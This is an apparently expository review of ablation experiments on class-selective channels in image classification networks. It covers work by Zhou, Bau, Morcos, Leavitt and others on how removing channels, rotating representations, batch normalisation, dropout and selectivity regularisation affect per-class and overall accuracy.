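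Even that count wouldn't measure how well the network would have performed if it had never learned those channels. Ranadive and colleagues point out that ablation can't test whether having selectivity is beneficial, or whether networks need to learn it. The batch normalisation result is closer to such a test because it compares separately trained networks, but they differed in more than selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos later tested this more directly by changing selectivity during training.

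Morcos and colleagues also warned that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features, so their result might not apply to channels that detect an edge or a texture. In a summary on DeepMind's website, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) are less careful about this distinction and use "selective" and "easily interpretable" interchangeably. They conclude that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated images. But an edge detector is easy to interpret and may still have a class selectivity index near 0, in which case Morcos and colleagues would have counted it as unselective.

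Feature-selective channels do seem to matter in some networks. Amjad and colleagues cite work by J. Ukita, who found that removing orientation-selective filters from shallow layers did more damage than removing unselective ones. If the important early channels in the CIFAR-10 network were also edge detectors useful for every class, that could explain why channels with a low class selectivity index mattered most there. *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* reports that music-selective units were important for detecting natural sounds in a network trained on that task, even though the training sounds contained no music. It suggests that these units respond to general features that many other sounds share.

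## Counting the damage class by class: the AlexNet and ResNet-18 experiments

Removing a channel that matters to only one class has little effect on total accuracy, even if accuracy on that class falls sharply. Zhou and colleagues made this point in reply to the DeepMind experiments. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on ImageNet and Places365, and removed one channel at a time. After each removal they recorded the class accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost on each class.

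### The bed channel

The main example is a channel in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) of the AlexNet trained on Places365. The images that activate it most show beds. Removing the channel lowers accuracy over all 365 classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy falls by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

Every class has the same number of validation images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. Youth hostels account for 23/365 = 0.06 points of it and bedrooms for 15/365 = 0.04, together about half of the 0.2 points lost. Zhou and colleagues used 200 validation images per class, or 73,000 in total, so a drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 146 correct answers, including 46 on youth hostels and 30 on bedrooms. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a loss of 23 points on one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.023 points.

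### How common large class drops are

Other channels follow the same pattern. Removing one that responds to waterfalls lowers accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduces it for fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a channel that responds to signs on a white background matters most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Accuracy on a few classes rises slightly when a channel is removed, but Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between those classes and the channel.

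Removing any single channel from conv5 of the Places network lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the effect on individual classes was much larger. The largest drop for a single class was 50 points, and removing a channel reduced accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the channels.

Some of this is chance, because the largest of 365 drops will be above zero even for a channel that matters equally to every class. Suppose removing a channel turns 2% of the answers in every class from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. The change in accuracy for a class of 200 images then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the largest of 365 drops would be about 4 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with only 50 validation images each, the largest drop would be about 9 points. A 10-point drop is therefore much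 better evidence that a channel matters more to one class on Places365 than on ImageNet.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, report an ImageNet example far beyond that range. Their automated method labeled one channel as responding to "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", and removing that channel lowered accuracy on the guacamole class by 84%. They chose this example as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the typical channel.

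### Removing the channels a class needs most

Zhou and colleagues also ran a greedy ablation for every class in the Places network, at each step removing the channel whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. On average, a class's accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Since the average class starts at 50.6%, ten of the layer's 256 channels account for most of a typical class's accuracy. Removing randomly chosen channels made almost no difference.

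The random sequence of channels is a weak comparison because the greedy search picks the most harmful of about 250 candidates at every step. Zhou and colleagues also don't describe using separate images to choose the channels, so some of the measured damage may be specific to the validation images.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided that second problem by ranking channels on training images and measuring the damage on held-out images. They ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365 by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on a class. For ski resorts, the top four channels detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

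| Channels removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort figures come from a balanced two-way test, in which half of the images are ski resorts, so they are not on the same scale as the class drops of Zhou and colleagues. If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, it gets nearly all of the other half right, and an accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognises 28% without the top four channels and 7% without the top 20, so removing four channels would lower recognition of this class by about 35 points.

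The ski resort result also holds on average across the 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for each class in turn reduced two-way accuracy to an average of 53.0%. Keeping only those 20 channels reduced it by an average of just 3.6 points from the full network's accuracy.

Even so, the 20 ski resort channels also help classify other scenes. Misclassifying every ski resort image could lower overall accuracy by at most 100/365 = 0.27 points, so at least 0.4 of the 0.7 points lost must come from other classes. The last row of the table doesn't show that the network can tell ski resorts from other snowy places. Most scenes contain no snow, so a network with little more than a snow detector could still do well at separating ski resorts from all other scenes.

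Bau and colleagues found support for the ranking in a test that sets no channel to zero. They made tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom. Activity fell in the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in channels for beds, heads and sofas. Across more than 1,000 altered images, the channels that changed most were those that ablation had ranked as important for the original class or the new one.

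Language models seem to spread individual facts more widely. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong.

### Does selectivity predict the damage?

Zhou and colleagues compared four properties of each channel in the Places AlexNet with the accuracy lost when they removed that channel, to find out which removals do the most damage. They plot losses as negative numbers, so a positive correlation in their plots means that removing channels with higher values of the property does less damage. The table gives the direction of each correlation in words.

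| Property of the channel | Overall accuracy lost | Largest loss on one class |
|---|---|---|
| Higher selectivity index | Less | More |
| Higher correlation with the predicted probability of a class | Less | More |
| Closer match to a labelled visual concept | Less | More, but a weaker relation |
| Larger L1 norm of the filter's weights | More | More |

The opposite results for selectivity are compatible because a channel can matter a lot for one class and little for overall accuracy. Suppose removing a selective channel lowers accuracy by 30 points on one class and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while removing an unselective channel lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on every class. The selective channel's largest class drop is 100 times as large, but removing it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.08 points, compared with 0.3 for the other. Real networks contain both kinds. In a small MNIST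 network, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found some units that mattered for most digits, some that mattered only for particular digits, and some that did not matter at all.

Depth may explain part of these correlations. Zhou and colleagues say the plots cover all the units in the network. If the plots combine layers, selectivity and class damage could be correlated simply because late channels are both more selective and closer to the class scores.

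The L1 norm predicted damage better here than one might expect from the DeepMind results. The baseline AlexNet has no batch normalisation, so the size of a filter's weights directly affects the size of its output. Large weights are still an unreliable guide to individual channels. Chen (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, found that perturbing the 10% of neurons with the highest weights could reduce accuracy by 45 to 80%, compared with 3 to 7% for random perturbations. But about a third of those neurons had minimal effect, and the high-weight neurons overlapped little with the important ones across architectures and datasets.

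Removing a channel with a high selectivity index can also do the most damage to a class other than the one that activates it most. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five AlexNets trained on Places365 from different random starting weights. They trained a simple classifier on the conv5 channels of three networks to predict which class each channel's removal would damage most, and tested it on the other two. The classifier received a channel's selectivity for every class, not just the highest value, and was right for 38.08% of the test channels. Using correlations with class probabilities as the input instead gave 38.28%, using matches to labelled concepts gave 38.67%, and averaging the three predictions gave 39.06%.

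Two networks have 512 conv5 channels between them, so these scores correspond to about 195, 196, 198 and 200 correct predictions. These differences are too small to show that one property is better than another. All four scores are far above the 0.27% expected from random guesses, although always guessing the class that is most often the most damaged would also beat random guessing. The test is also hard, because there are only 768 channels to learn from and naming the second most damaged class earns no credit, so "bedroom" would count as wrong for the bed channel.

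The concept results suggest why selectivity for a single class is a limited predictor. Bau and colleagues found that VGG-16 channels important to many scene classes matched visual concepts better than channels important to one class or none. A tree detector, for example, can help identify a ski resort without responding more strongly to ski resorts than to other places with trees.

Scores that include a channel's effect on the output can do better than scores based on activity alone. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each channel in a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the network's highest class score for each image. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely tied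 to the "black widow" class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across ImageNet's classes, they could eliminate a class by removing fewer channels when they chose them from groups based on contributions rather than activations. The method was less effective in a vision transformer, but they had made only a simple adaptation of it for that model.

### Are channels special directions?

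Zhou and colleagues tested whether the large class drops were specific to channels or whether removing any direction from the activation space would harm some class. They ablated randomly rotated directions in conv5 of AlexNet and in the last stage of ResNet-18. In both networks, removing a channel generally caused a larger maximum class drop than removing a random direction. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but only very slightly.

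A simple case shows how this difference can arise. Suppose an image activates one of 256 channels at a strength of 16 and leaves the rest at zero. Removing that channel deletes the whole response, while removing any other channel deletes nothing. A random rotation spreads the response over 256 coordinates, each with a typical size of 16/√256 = 1, so removing any one of them has only a small effect. The rotation keeps the total squared activity at 256 but changes how much of it a single removal can delete for one image, or for a class of similar images.

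In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues ran a related test, counting how many distinct labelled concepts the channels matched. When they applied a full random rotation to conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier dataset with 205 scene classes, the count fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it. The drop contradicts the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that channels are no more meaningful than random combinations of them. The ablation test shows that the network's accuracy on particular classes also depends more on the channel axes than on random directions.

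The activation function probably helps to create these special axes. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the concept test on a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, neither of which has an activation function where a block's output joins its shortcut. Rotation no longer reduced the number of interpretable channels, though these networks had far fewer to begin with.

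*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested whether training could undo a random rotation of the representation in a small convolutional network that had reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Retraining could not reverse the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly. The channel axes therefore matter within a network, but independently trained networks did not settle on the same ones. Except in the narrowest networks, the neurons of two trained networks matched each other less closely than those of two random networks.

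### Batch normalisation and dropout

How much a class depends on single channels also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of the Places AlexNet. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the largest class drops became smaller throughout the network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation also greatly reduced the number of concept detectors. They suggest that putting all channels on a similar scale makes it easier for the network to rotate the axes of its representation during training, much as they had done with random rotations.

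Dropout had a stronger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained another version, switching off a random half of the conv5 channels at each training step. The maximum class drop fell greatly for every channel in that layer, and fewer channels matched labelled concepts. Overall accuracy was 2% lower.

Redundancy is a likely reason, as it was for the MNIST perceptrons trained with dropout. If a class depended on one channel, dropout would remove that channel in half of the training steps. If five channels carried the same information, dropout would remove all five in only about 3% (0.5⁵) of the steps, and removing one of them after training would do little damage.

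The effect of dropout depends on where it is applied. With dropout in conv5, the drops in class accuracy became larger in conv4, the layer before it, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as compensation. The standard AlexNet already uses dropout in its fully connected layers. When Bau and colleagues removed it, conv5 had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors, so dropout in those layers seems to favour object detectors.

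### What the class drops change about the 2018 finding

Morcos and colleagues had argued that studying highly selective channels could be misleading, partly because removing them did no more damage than removing others. The argument about damage fails for networks with hundreds of classes, where the drops in class accuracy show that a selective channel can be essential for recognising youth hostels or waterfalls even if removing it barely changes overall accuracy. Someone who wants to know why a network fails on a particular class has good reason to look at such channels.

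Zhou and colleagues agree with the original finding about overall accuracy. Later work on ResNet-50 by Ranadive and colleagues also supports it, because removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels at random.

The averaging argument is weaker for the CIFAR-10 network, which produced the clearest negative correlation between selectivity and damage. With ten classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points. If selective channels in that network caused large class drops, the drops should have been noticeable in overall accuracy too. Batch normalisation is a more plausible explanation, since the CIFAR-10 network used it and the baseline AlexNet did not. Measuring class drops in CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without batch normalisation would test this.

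## Removing groups of channels

If removing a single channel does little damage, the channel may be redundant or the network may not use it. Removing channels in groups can distinguish these cases.

### Redundant and inactive channels

Amjad and colleagues found both cases in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. In its third hidden layer, only about 70 neurons were active. Removing them left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth hidden layer, the 100 highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network stopped classifying. Many neurons beyond the first 100 were therefore active and informative, but the network could do without them as long as the others remained.

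Larger convolutional networks can be even more redundant. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) removed channels from the last convolutional stage and trained a new linear classifier on the rest. The table shows the accuracy when Shu chose the channels at random.

| Network and test | Intact | 50% removed | 90% removed | 98% removed |
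|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 87.5% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 77.8% | 75.1% | 49.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 59.6% |
| DenseNet-121, dog breeds | 79.0% | 76.0% | 57.6% | 21.4% |

ConvNeXt-Base has 1,024 channels in this stage, so 103 random channels did almost as well as all of them. Shu's selection method, which looks for channels with large and dissimilar responses, was no better than random selection at 90% removal and 1.5 points better at 98%. The two DenseNet rows show that redundancy also depends on the task, since the same network lost under 3 points on CIFAR-100 at 90% removal but 21 points on dog breeds.

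Training a new classifier reduces these losses because it can give the remaining channels larger weights. The results show that those channels contain the information, but not that the original classifier could have used it. In a separate test, Shu kept the classifier, set channels to zero, and measured the average probability that the network gave to "Birman" for photographs of Birman cats. With 70% of the channels removed at random, the probability was 0.83. It fell to 0.61 when Shu first removed the channels most closely tied to the tail in one reference photograph. Redundancy therefore protects a class better against random losses than against losses concentrated on one of its features.

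Channels can also be informative only in combination, which is called synergy. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two on-off neurons and two classes. Exactly one neuron is on for images of class A, and either both or neither are on for images of class B. If each neuron is on for half of the images in each class, its class means are equal and its selectivity index is 0. But the two neurons together identify the class perfectly, and removing either one reduces accuracy to chance.

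It isn't clear where in a network redundancy and synergy are most common. Amjad and colleagues suspected more redundancy in deeper layers, because removing neurons there did less damage. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* instead found that redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy the last, using the O-information, a statistic that compares the redundancy and synergy in a group of neurons. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because damage from ablation and the statistics of joint activity are different kinds of evidence.

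### Removing neurons in order of selectivity

In Amjad and colleagues' networks, selectivity predicted importance better when they ranked neurons within each layer than across all layers, so cumulative removal alone doesn't explain why their result differs from that of Morcos and colleagues. Amjad and colleagues measured selectivity with the divergence measure described earlier, not the selectivity index. In the first hidden layer of a network trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images in ten classes, removing the most selective neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random, and removing the least selective first did less.

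In the second hidden layer of the FashionMNIST network, removing the most selective neurons did the most damage, but removing the least selective also did more damage than random removal. This may be because ranking by selectivity doesn't account for which class each neuron prefers. Amjad and colleagues point out that if one class is especially easy to recognise, every highly selective neuron might prefer it. Keeping only the most selective neurons would then preserve that class at the expense of the others, while a random selection would cover more classes.

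### Deleting object-selective units

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) report that removing some selective units improves classification. They studied AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. They removed units one at a time from the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each, and recorded the percentage change in the loss.

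Removal made the networks slightly worse on average, with a median increase in loss of 0.053% for fc6 in AlexNet and 0.023% for fc6 in VGG-19. But removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. The correlation between the selectivity index and the increase in loss was −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19 for fc6, but only about −0.1 in either network for fc7. These correlations are within single layers, so combining layers can't explain them.

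Removing some selective units reduced the loss. Removing one AlexNet unit with an index of 0.96 lowered it by 0.051%, while removing another with an index of 0.71 raised it by 0.293%. In fc6 of AlexNet, 597 of the 2,048 units with an above-median index reduced the loss when removed. Kanda and colleagues then measured the change in loss separately for each of these units' preferred category and for all other categories. The median change was an increase for the preferred category and a decrease for the rest, so a selective unit can help with its own category while slightly hurting others.

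The decrease in loss for the other categories was nearly inevitable, because Kanda and colleagues had picked units whose removal lowered the total loss, and each category makes up only a thousandth of the images. The increase in loss for the preferred category is more informative, because the selection did not require it.

The loss fell by only 0.051%, which may not have changed any of the networks' answers. The images were also unusually easy, because Kanda and colleagues used only the five validation images per category on which the networks performed best. They used the same 5,000 images to choose the 597 units and to measure the benefit of removing them. Testing on new images would show how much of the benefit was due to chance.

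Using five images per category also inflates the selectivity index. A unit that fired with equal strength for a random 10% of images would probably fire for at least three of the five images in some category, giving it an index of at least 0.71. The median index in fc6 of AlexNet was 0.90, so the typical unit seems to have a real preference for one category, but the scores depend partly on how rarely a unit fires. Kanda and colleagues call every unit below the median "non-selective", including units that respond 15 times as strongly to one category as to the average of the others. They acknowledge that "relatively non-selective" might be a better name.

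Selective units were no longer dispensable when many units were removed together. The experiment kept 1,000 units in a layer, varied the proportion that were selective, and measured how often the network's top five answers included the right category. In both networks, a mixture of selective and non-selective units did better than either kind alone.

Keeping a mixture of selective and non-selective units could work best because selective units help separate particular categories while less selective ones help with many. It could also be because the later layers were trained with a mixture as their input. Non-selective units are active more often, so for a given number of units, keeping only those gives the next layer an unusually large input, and keeping only selective units gives it an unusually small one. Retraining the later layers after each removal, as Shu did with the classifier, would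 help distinguish these explanations.

### Selective but quiet groups

How strongly a unit responds may explain why some selective groups matter more than others. Hayne and colleagues tested this in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 (a small network designed for phones) and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. They used 50 classes of 50 images each for AlexNet and eight classes for the other networks.

For each class and layer, they computed every unit's mean activation x for the chosen class and its mean activation y for a random set of other classes. They then rotated these coordinates to get a selectivity axis, proportional to x − y, and a magnitude axis, proportional to x + y. They divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each group into four by magnitude. Each cell of the resulting 4 × 4 grid held the same number of units, which is 256 in a layer of 4,096.

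They trained a linear probe to identify the class from each cell's activations. Separately, they set all the cell's units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes. This drop is the rank deficit, so if the correct class falls from first to 41st for an image, the deficit is 40. They averaged the deficit over the images of the chosen class.

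In all four networks, the cell with the highest selectivity and magnitude caused the largest deficit when removed. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other cells had much effect. The size of the deficit and the layer where it was largest varied by class. Removing this cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while the deficit for "junco" never exceeded 60 places and was largest in the second fully connected layer.

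The probes gave a different pattern. They did well on highly selective cells in general, including those whose removal cost the network little. A probe can learn large weights that make up for weak activations, but the weights in the network's next layer are fixed. Consider two channels that feed the next layer with the same weight:

| Channel | Mean for the class, x | Mean for other classes, y | x − y | Selectivity index | Input lost for the class if zeroed |
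|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Quiet | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The quiet channel has the higher index, but removing it takes away only a hundredth as much input as removing the other channel. A probe could multiply the quiet channel's activations by 100 and get averages of 10 and 1, which may be easier to tell apart than the other channel's 10 and 5.

The selectivity index for a class, (x − y)/(x + y), is a channel's position on Hayne and colleagues' selectivity axis divided by its position on their magnitude axis. Multiplying a channel's activations by 100 moves it far along both axes but leaves the index unchanged. A ranking by index therefore mixes channels that supply a lot of input to the next layer with others that supply almost none. A channel's effect also depends on its outgoing weights, so a weakly active channel with large weights can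 matter more than a strongly active one with small weights.

Probes also did well on units that responded less to the chosen class than to others, but removing those units didn't stop the network from recognising the class. This may be because removing a unit means setting it to zero, which changes nothing on photographs of a junco if the unit is already inactive for them. The network may still use that inactivity as evidence of a junco, since activity in the unit would suggest some other bird. Setting the unit to a high value on junco images would test this.

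Selectivity alone could account for some of what Hayne and colleagues interpret as an interaction between selectivity and magnitude. The most selective group contains a quarter of a layer's units, and x − y can vary widely within it. Since activations after a ReLU are never negative, a unit with a large x − y must also have a large x + y. The most active units in the group may therefore also have the largest x − y. Comparing more and less active units with the same x − y would separate the effect of magnitude from that of selectivity.

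The average rank deficit also doesn't show how many images the network got wrong. A deficit of 300 could mean that every bookcase image fell 300 places, or that 15 of the 50 fell from first to last while the rest didn't move. The same removal might also have damaged many other classes, which the score wouldn't show because it covers only images of the chosen class.

In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, more of the other cells also mattered. Hayne and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may spread class information across units, but they list MobileNetV2 and VGG16 as the networks that use it. The standard VGG16, from 2014, predates batch normalisation, while ResNet101 uses it. Correcting this makes the explanation fit the results better, because the damage was more widespread in the two networks with batch normalisation.

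### Eight filters chosen for one class

Chouman and colleagues chose groups of filters by class in their CIFAR-10 network, whose three convolutional layers have 32, 64 and 128 filters. They built a database of all 224 filters that users can search in ordinary language, for example by asking which filters respond to dogs. To test whether the network relies on the filters this search returns, they retrieved eight filters for each class and set their outputs to zero.

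Chouman and colleagues used only images that the intact network had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the eight chosen filters lowered accuracy by an average of 38.3 points, to 61.7%, while removing eight random filters lowered it by 3.6 points. Chouman and colleagues selected filters by what the filters respond to, whereas Zhou and colleagues' greedy search on AlexNet selected channels by the damage their removal caused. The Chouman result is therefore more direct evidence that filters' preference for a class predicts a loss of accuracy on that class when they are removed.

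This is also relevant to the 2018 CIFAR-10 results, because both networks use batch normalisation. Selective filters can matter as a group in such a network, even if removing one alone does little. The network here is much smaller, though, so each filter may contribute more to its performance.

The gap between removing chosen and random filters was 11.2 points with three filters removed, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. It grew by 3.7 points per filter over the first three removals, 7.1 over the next two and 3.1 over the last three. Redundancy could explain the initial speedup, since other filters can compensate for the early removals. The later slowdown could mean that the filters lower in the ranking matter less.

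Random filters are a weaker control if they differ from the chosen ones in other ways. The chosen filters may respond more strongly, which Hayne and colleagues found to be important, or come from different layers. A better comparison would use random filters from the same layers with the same average activity. The reported drop covers only images of the chosen class, so measuring the effect on the other nine classes would also help.

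Chouman and colleagues write that they used 100 correctly classified test images per class, but the caption of their results table gives 1,000 per class. The larger number can't be right, because CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class and the network's accuracy is 84.66%, which leaves an average of about 847 correctly classified images per class. The 1,000 is probably the total for all ten classes.

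For deer, the gap between chosen and random filters was only 4.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 for the other nine classes. Chouman and colleagues note that only 24 filters are selective for deer, compared with 29 to 57 for other classes, and that deer selectivity is more evenly distributed. But having fewer selective filters should make deer more vulnerable, since eight filters are a third of 24 and only a seventh of 57. The network may instead recognise deer using filters that respond more strongly to other animals. Or it may tend to classify images as deer when it has little evidence for any class, which would limit the effect of removing deer-selective filters on deer images. Counting the wrong answers for the other classes would test this second explanation, because "deer" should appear unusually often among them if it is correct.

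### How Chouman and colleagues assign filters to classes

To find filters for a class, the system selects those with a higher selectivity score for that class than for any other. The formula in the appendix can't be used for this because it is the entropy score, which combines all ten class shares into a single number per filter. Each filter would therefore have the same score for all ten classes.

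The system must have used a score that differs between classes. The appendix lists filter 81 in the third layer with a score of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. These scores can't be class shares either, because they add up to more than 1. The scores could be mean activations, which the database lists for each filter's top classes, or a version of the selectivity index computed separately for each class.

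Mean activation, share and the class-specific index all assign a filter to the same class, because the class with the highest mean activation in a filter also has the highest share and the highest index. The choice of measure does affect which eight filters rank first among those assigned to a class. Ranking by mean activation would favour strongly active filters, while ranking by the index could favour weakly active ones.

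The assignment rule made a clear difference in a second experiment, which amplified filters instead of removing them. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, Chouman and colleagues took an image of the first class and multiplied the outputs of eight filters for the second, the target class, by 30, 50 or 70. They counted a success if the network's answer changed to the target class and that class's probability rose by more than 0.1.

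| How they chose the filters | Successful trials out of 270 |
|---|---|
| Selectivity ranking, only filters assigned to the target class | 76.3% |
| Selectivity ranking alone | 58.9% |
| Random | 6.7% |

Without the rule, a search for cat filters could return filter 81, and amplifying it would make the network more likely to predict "dog". The advantage of 17.4 points comes from excluding such filters. The 270 trials cover 90 pairs at three factors, with only one image per pair at each factor, so they provide little evidence about how success varies between images of the same class.

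Amplifying the filters shows what they can make the network do, which may differ from what they normally do. Multiplying by 70 raises one first-layer filter's maximum activation from 0.31 to 21.7, far outside its usual range. With a factor of 10, the success rate was only 44%.

Multiplication also has no effect on a filter that outputs zero. A perfect dog detector would output zero on a photograph of a truck, and multiplying that by 70 would still give zero. The test therefore favours filters that respond somewhat to the original image, and could miss the most selective ones. If vehicle filters output zero on animals more often than animal filters do on vehicles, this might help to explain why changing vehicles into animals succeeded in 78% of trials but changing animals into vehicles in only 36%. Adding a fixed amount to each filter's output instead would avoid the problem.

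## Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation can show that a trained network relies on its bed channel to recognise youth hostels, but it cannot show that the network needed to learn such a channel. With different training, the network might have spread the same information over ten channels that each respond weakly to beds. Testing this requires training networks that differ in selectivity and comparing their accuracy, which Leavitt and Morcos did in a paper posted in 2020 and published at ICLR in 2021.

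### A selectivity term in the loss

Training normally minimises the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct class. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term, the selectivity regulariser:

loss = −Σ_c y_c · log(ŷ_c) − α · μ_SI

Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, ŷ_c is the predicted probability of class c, and μ_SI is the network's mean selectivity index. Because training minimises the loss, a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training. The method needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, as the selectivity index does, because training uses the score's gradient. A count such as top-60 precision is unsuitable because it changes in jumps.

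The mean index is an average within each layer and then across layers:

μ_SI = (1/L) · Σ_l [(1/U_l) · Σ_u SI_u]

The class selectivity index of channel u, SI_u, enters the loss with a weight of α/(L · U_l), where L is the number of layers and U_l is the number of channels in layer l. This weighting makes every layer count equally, so a channel in a layer of 64 channels has eight times the weight of one in a layer of 512.

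Whether a value of α is large depends on how the selectivity term compares with the cross-entropy. A network that gives equal probability to all 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet has a cross-entropy of log 200 = 5.3. At α = −1, a mean index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. At α = 5, raising the mean index from 0.35 to 1 would lower the loss by 3.25, more than half of the 5.3 that perfect classification would remove. Low accuracy at such a setting may only mean that the selectivity term has outweighed the cross-entropy, so small values of α are more informative.

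### Few images per class in each batch

During training, Leavitt and Morcos computed the index on batches with about 20 images per class for ResNet18 and about 26 for the two CIFAR-10 networks. ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet had the fewest images per class, with seven in each batch of 1,400.

By the earlier approximation for chance scores, a channel with no class preference would have an index of about 0.23 in a ResNet18 batch and 0.34 in a ResNet50 batch. The regulariser acts on this chance part as well as on real preferences, so penalising selectivity also pushes channels to vary less from image to image relative to their mean, whatever the cause of the variation.

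An easy way to lower a channel's class selectivity index is to add a positive constant to its activations, which removes no information. For example, an on-off channel that responds to five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has an index of 0.38. If it outputs 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, its index is only 0.03.

Leavitt and Morcos have some evidence that the penalty did more than add constants, because it also lowered precision and mutual information, which don't change when a constant is added. But these results don't show how much of the fall in the selectivity index came from constants.

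### Less selective networks

For each value of α, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting points, or five for ResNet50. They used validation images to choose the best epoch (pass through the training data) of each run, and measured accuracy on separate test images. In the table, the ResNet20 indices after the penalty are calculated from the reported reductions by factors of about 2.5 and 20.

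| Network and dataset | Mean index without penalty | Mean index with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |

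ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% at α = −1, or about 200 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. Accuracy was significantly above the baseline at every tested α from −0.1 to −2.5 and returned to the baseline at −3. It fell increasingly steeply once the mean selectivity index dropped below 0.10. ResNet50 gained more than one percentage point on the same dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty didn't raise accuracy, but the networks tolerated large reductions in selectivity. An index of 0.01 means that a channel responds only about 2% more strongly to its top class than to the average of the others. Leavitt and Morcos write that ResNet20 learns more than three times the selectivity it needs for maximum accuracy, which is a slight overstatement. The factor of 2.5 in their abstract is safer, because accuracy was already significantly lower at α = −1, where the mean index had fallen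 from 0.22 to 0.07, a factor of just over three.

The 2-point gain is harder to interpret than the tolerance. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that ordinary levels of selectivity limit ResNet18's accuracy, but the added loss term may have helped by reducing overfitting, as many such terms can. A comparison with well-tuned alternatives, such as stronger weight decay, would show whether selectivity has a special role. The baseline also left room for improvement. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* lists 61.8% for ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet, although with a different network and training procedure.

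A second experiment makes the special role more doubtful. Leavitt and Morcos replaced the index in the loss with d′, the difference between the means in standard deviations, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every activation. Across channels, d′ and the index had a correlation of 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20. Penalising d′ did only modest harm, which supports the finding that networks don't need much class preference in single channels. But it didn't improve ResNet18, so the gain from penalising the index may depend on something else that the index penalty changes, such as the channels' average activity.

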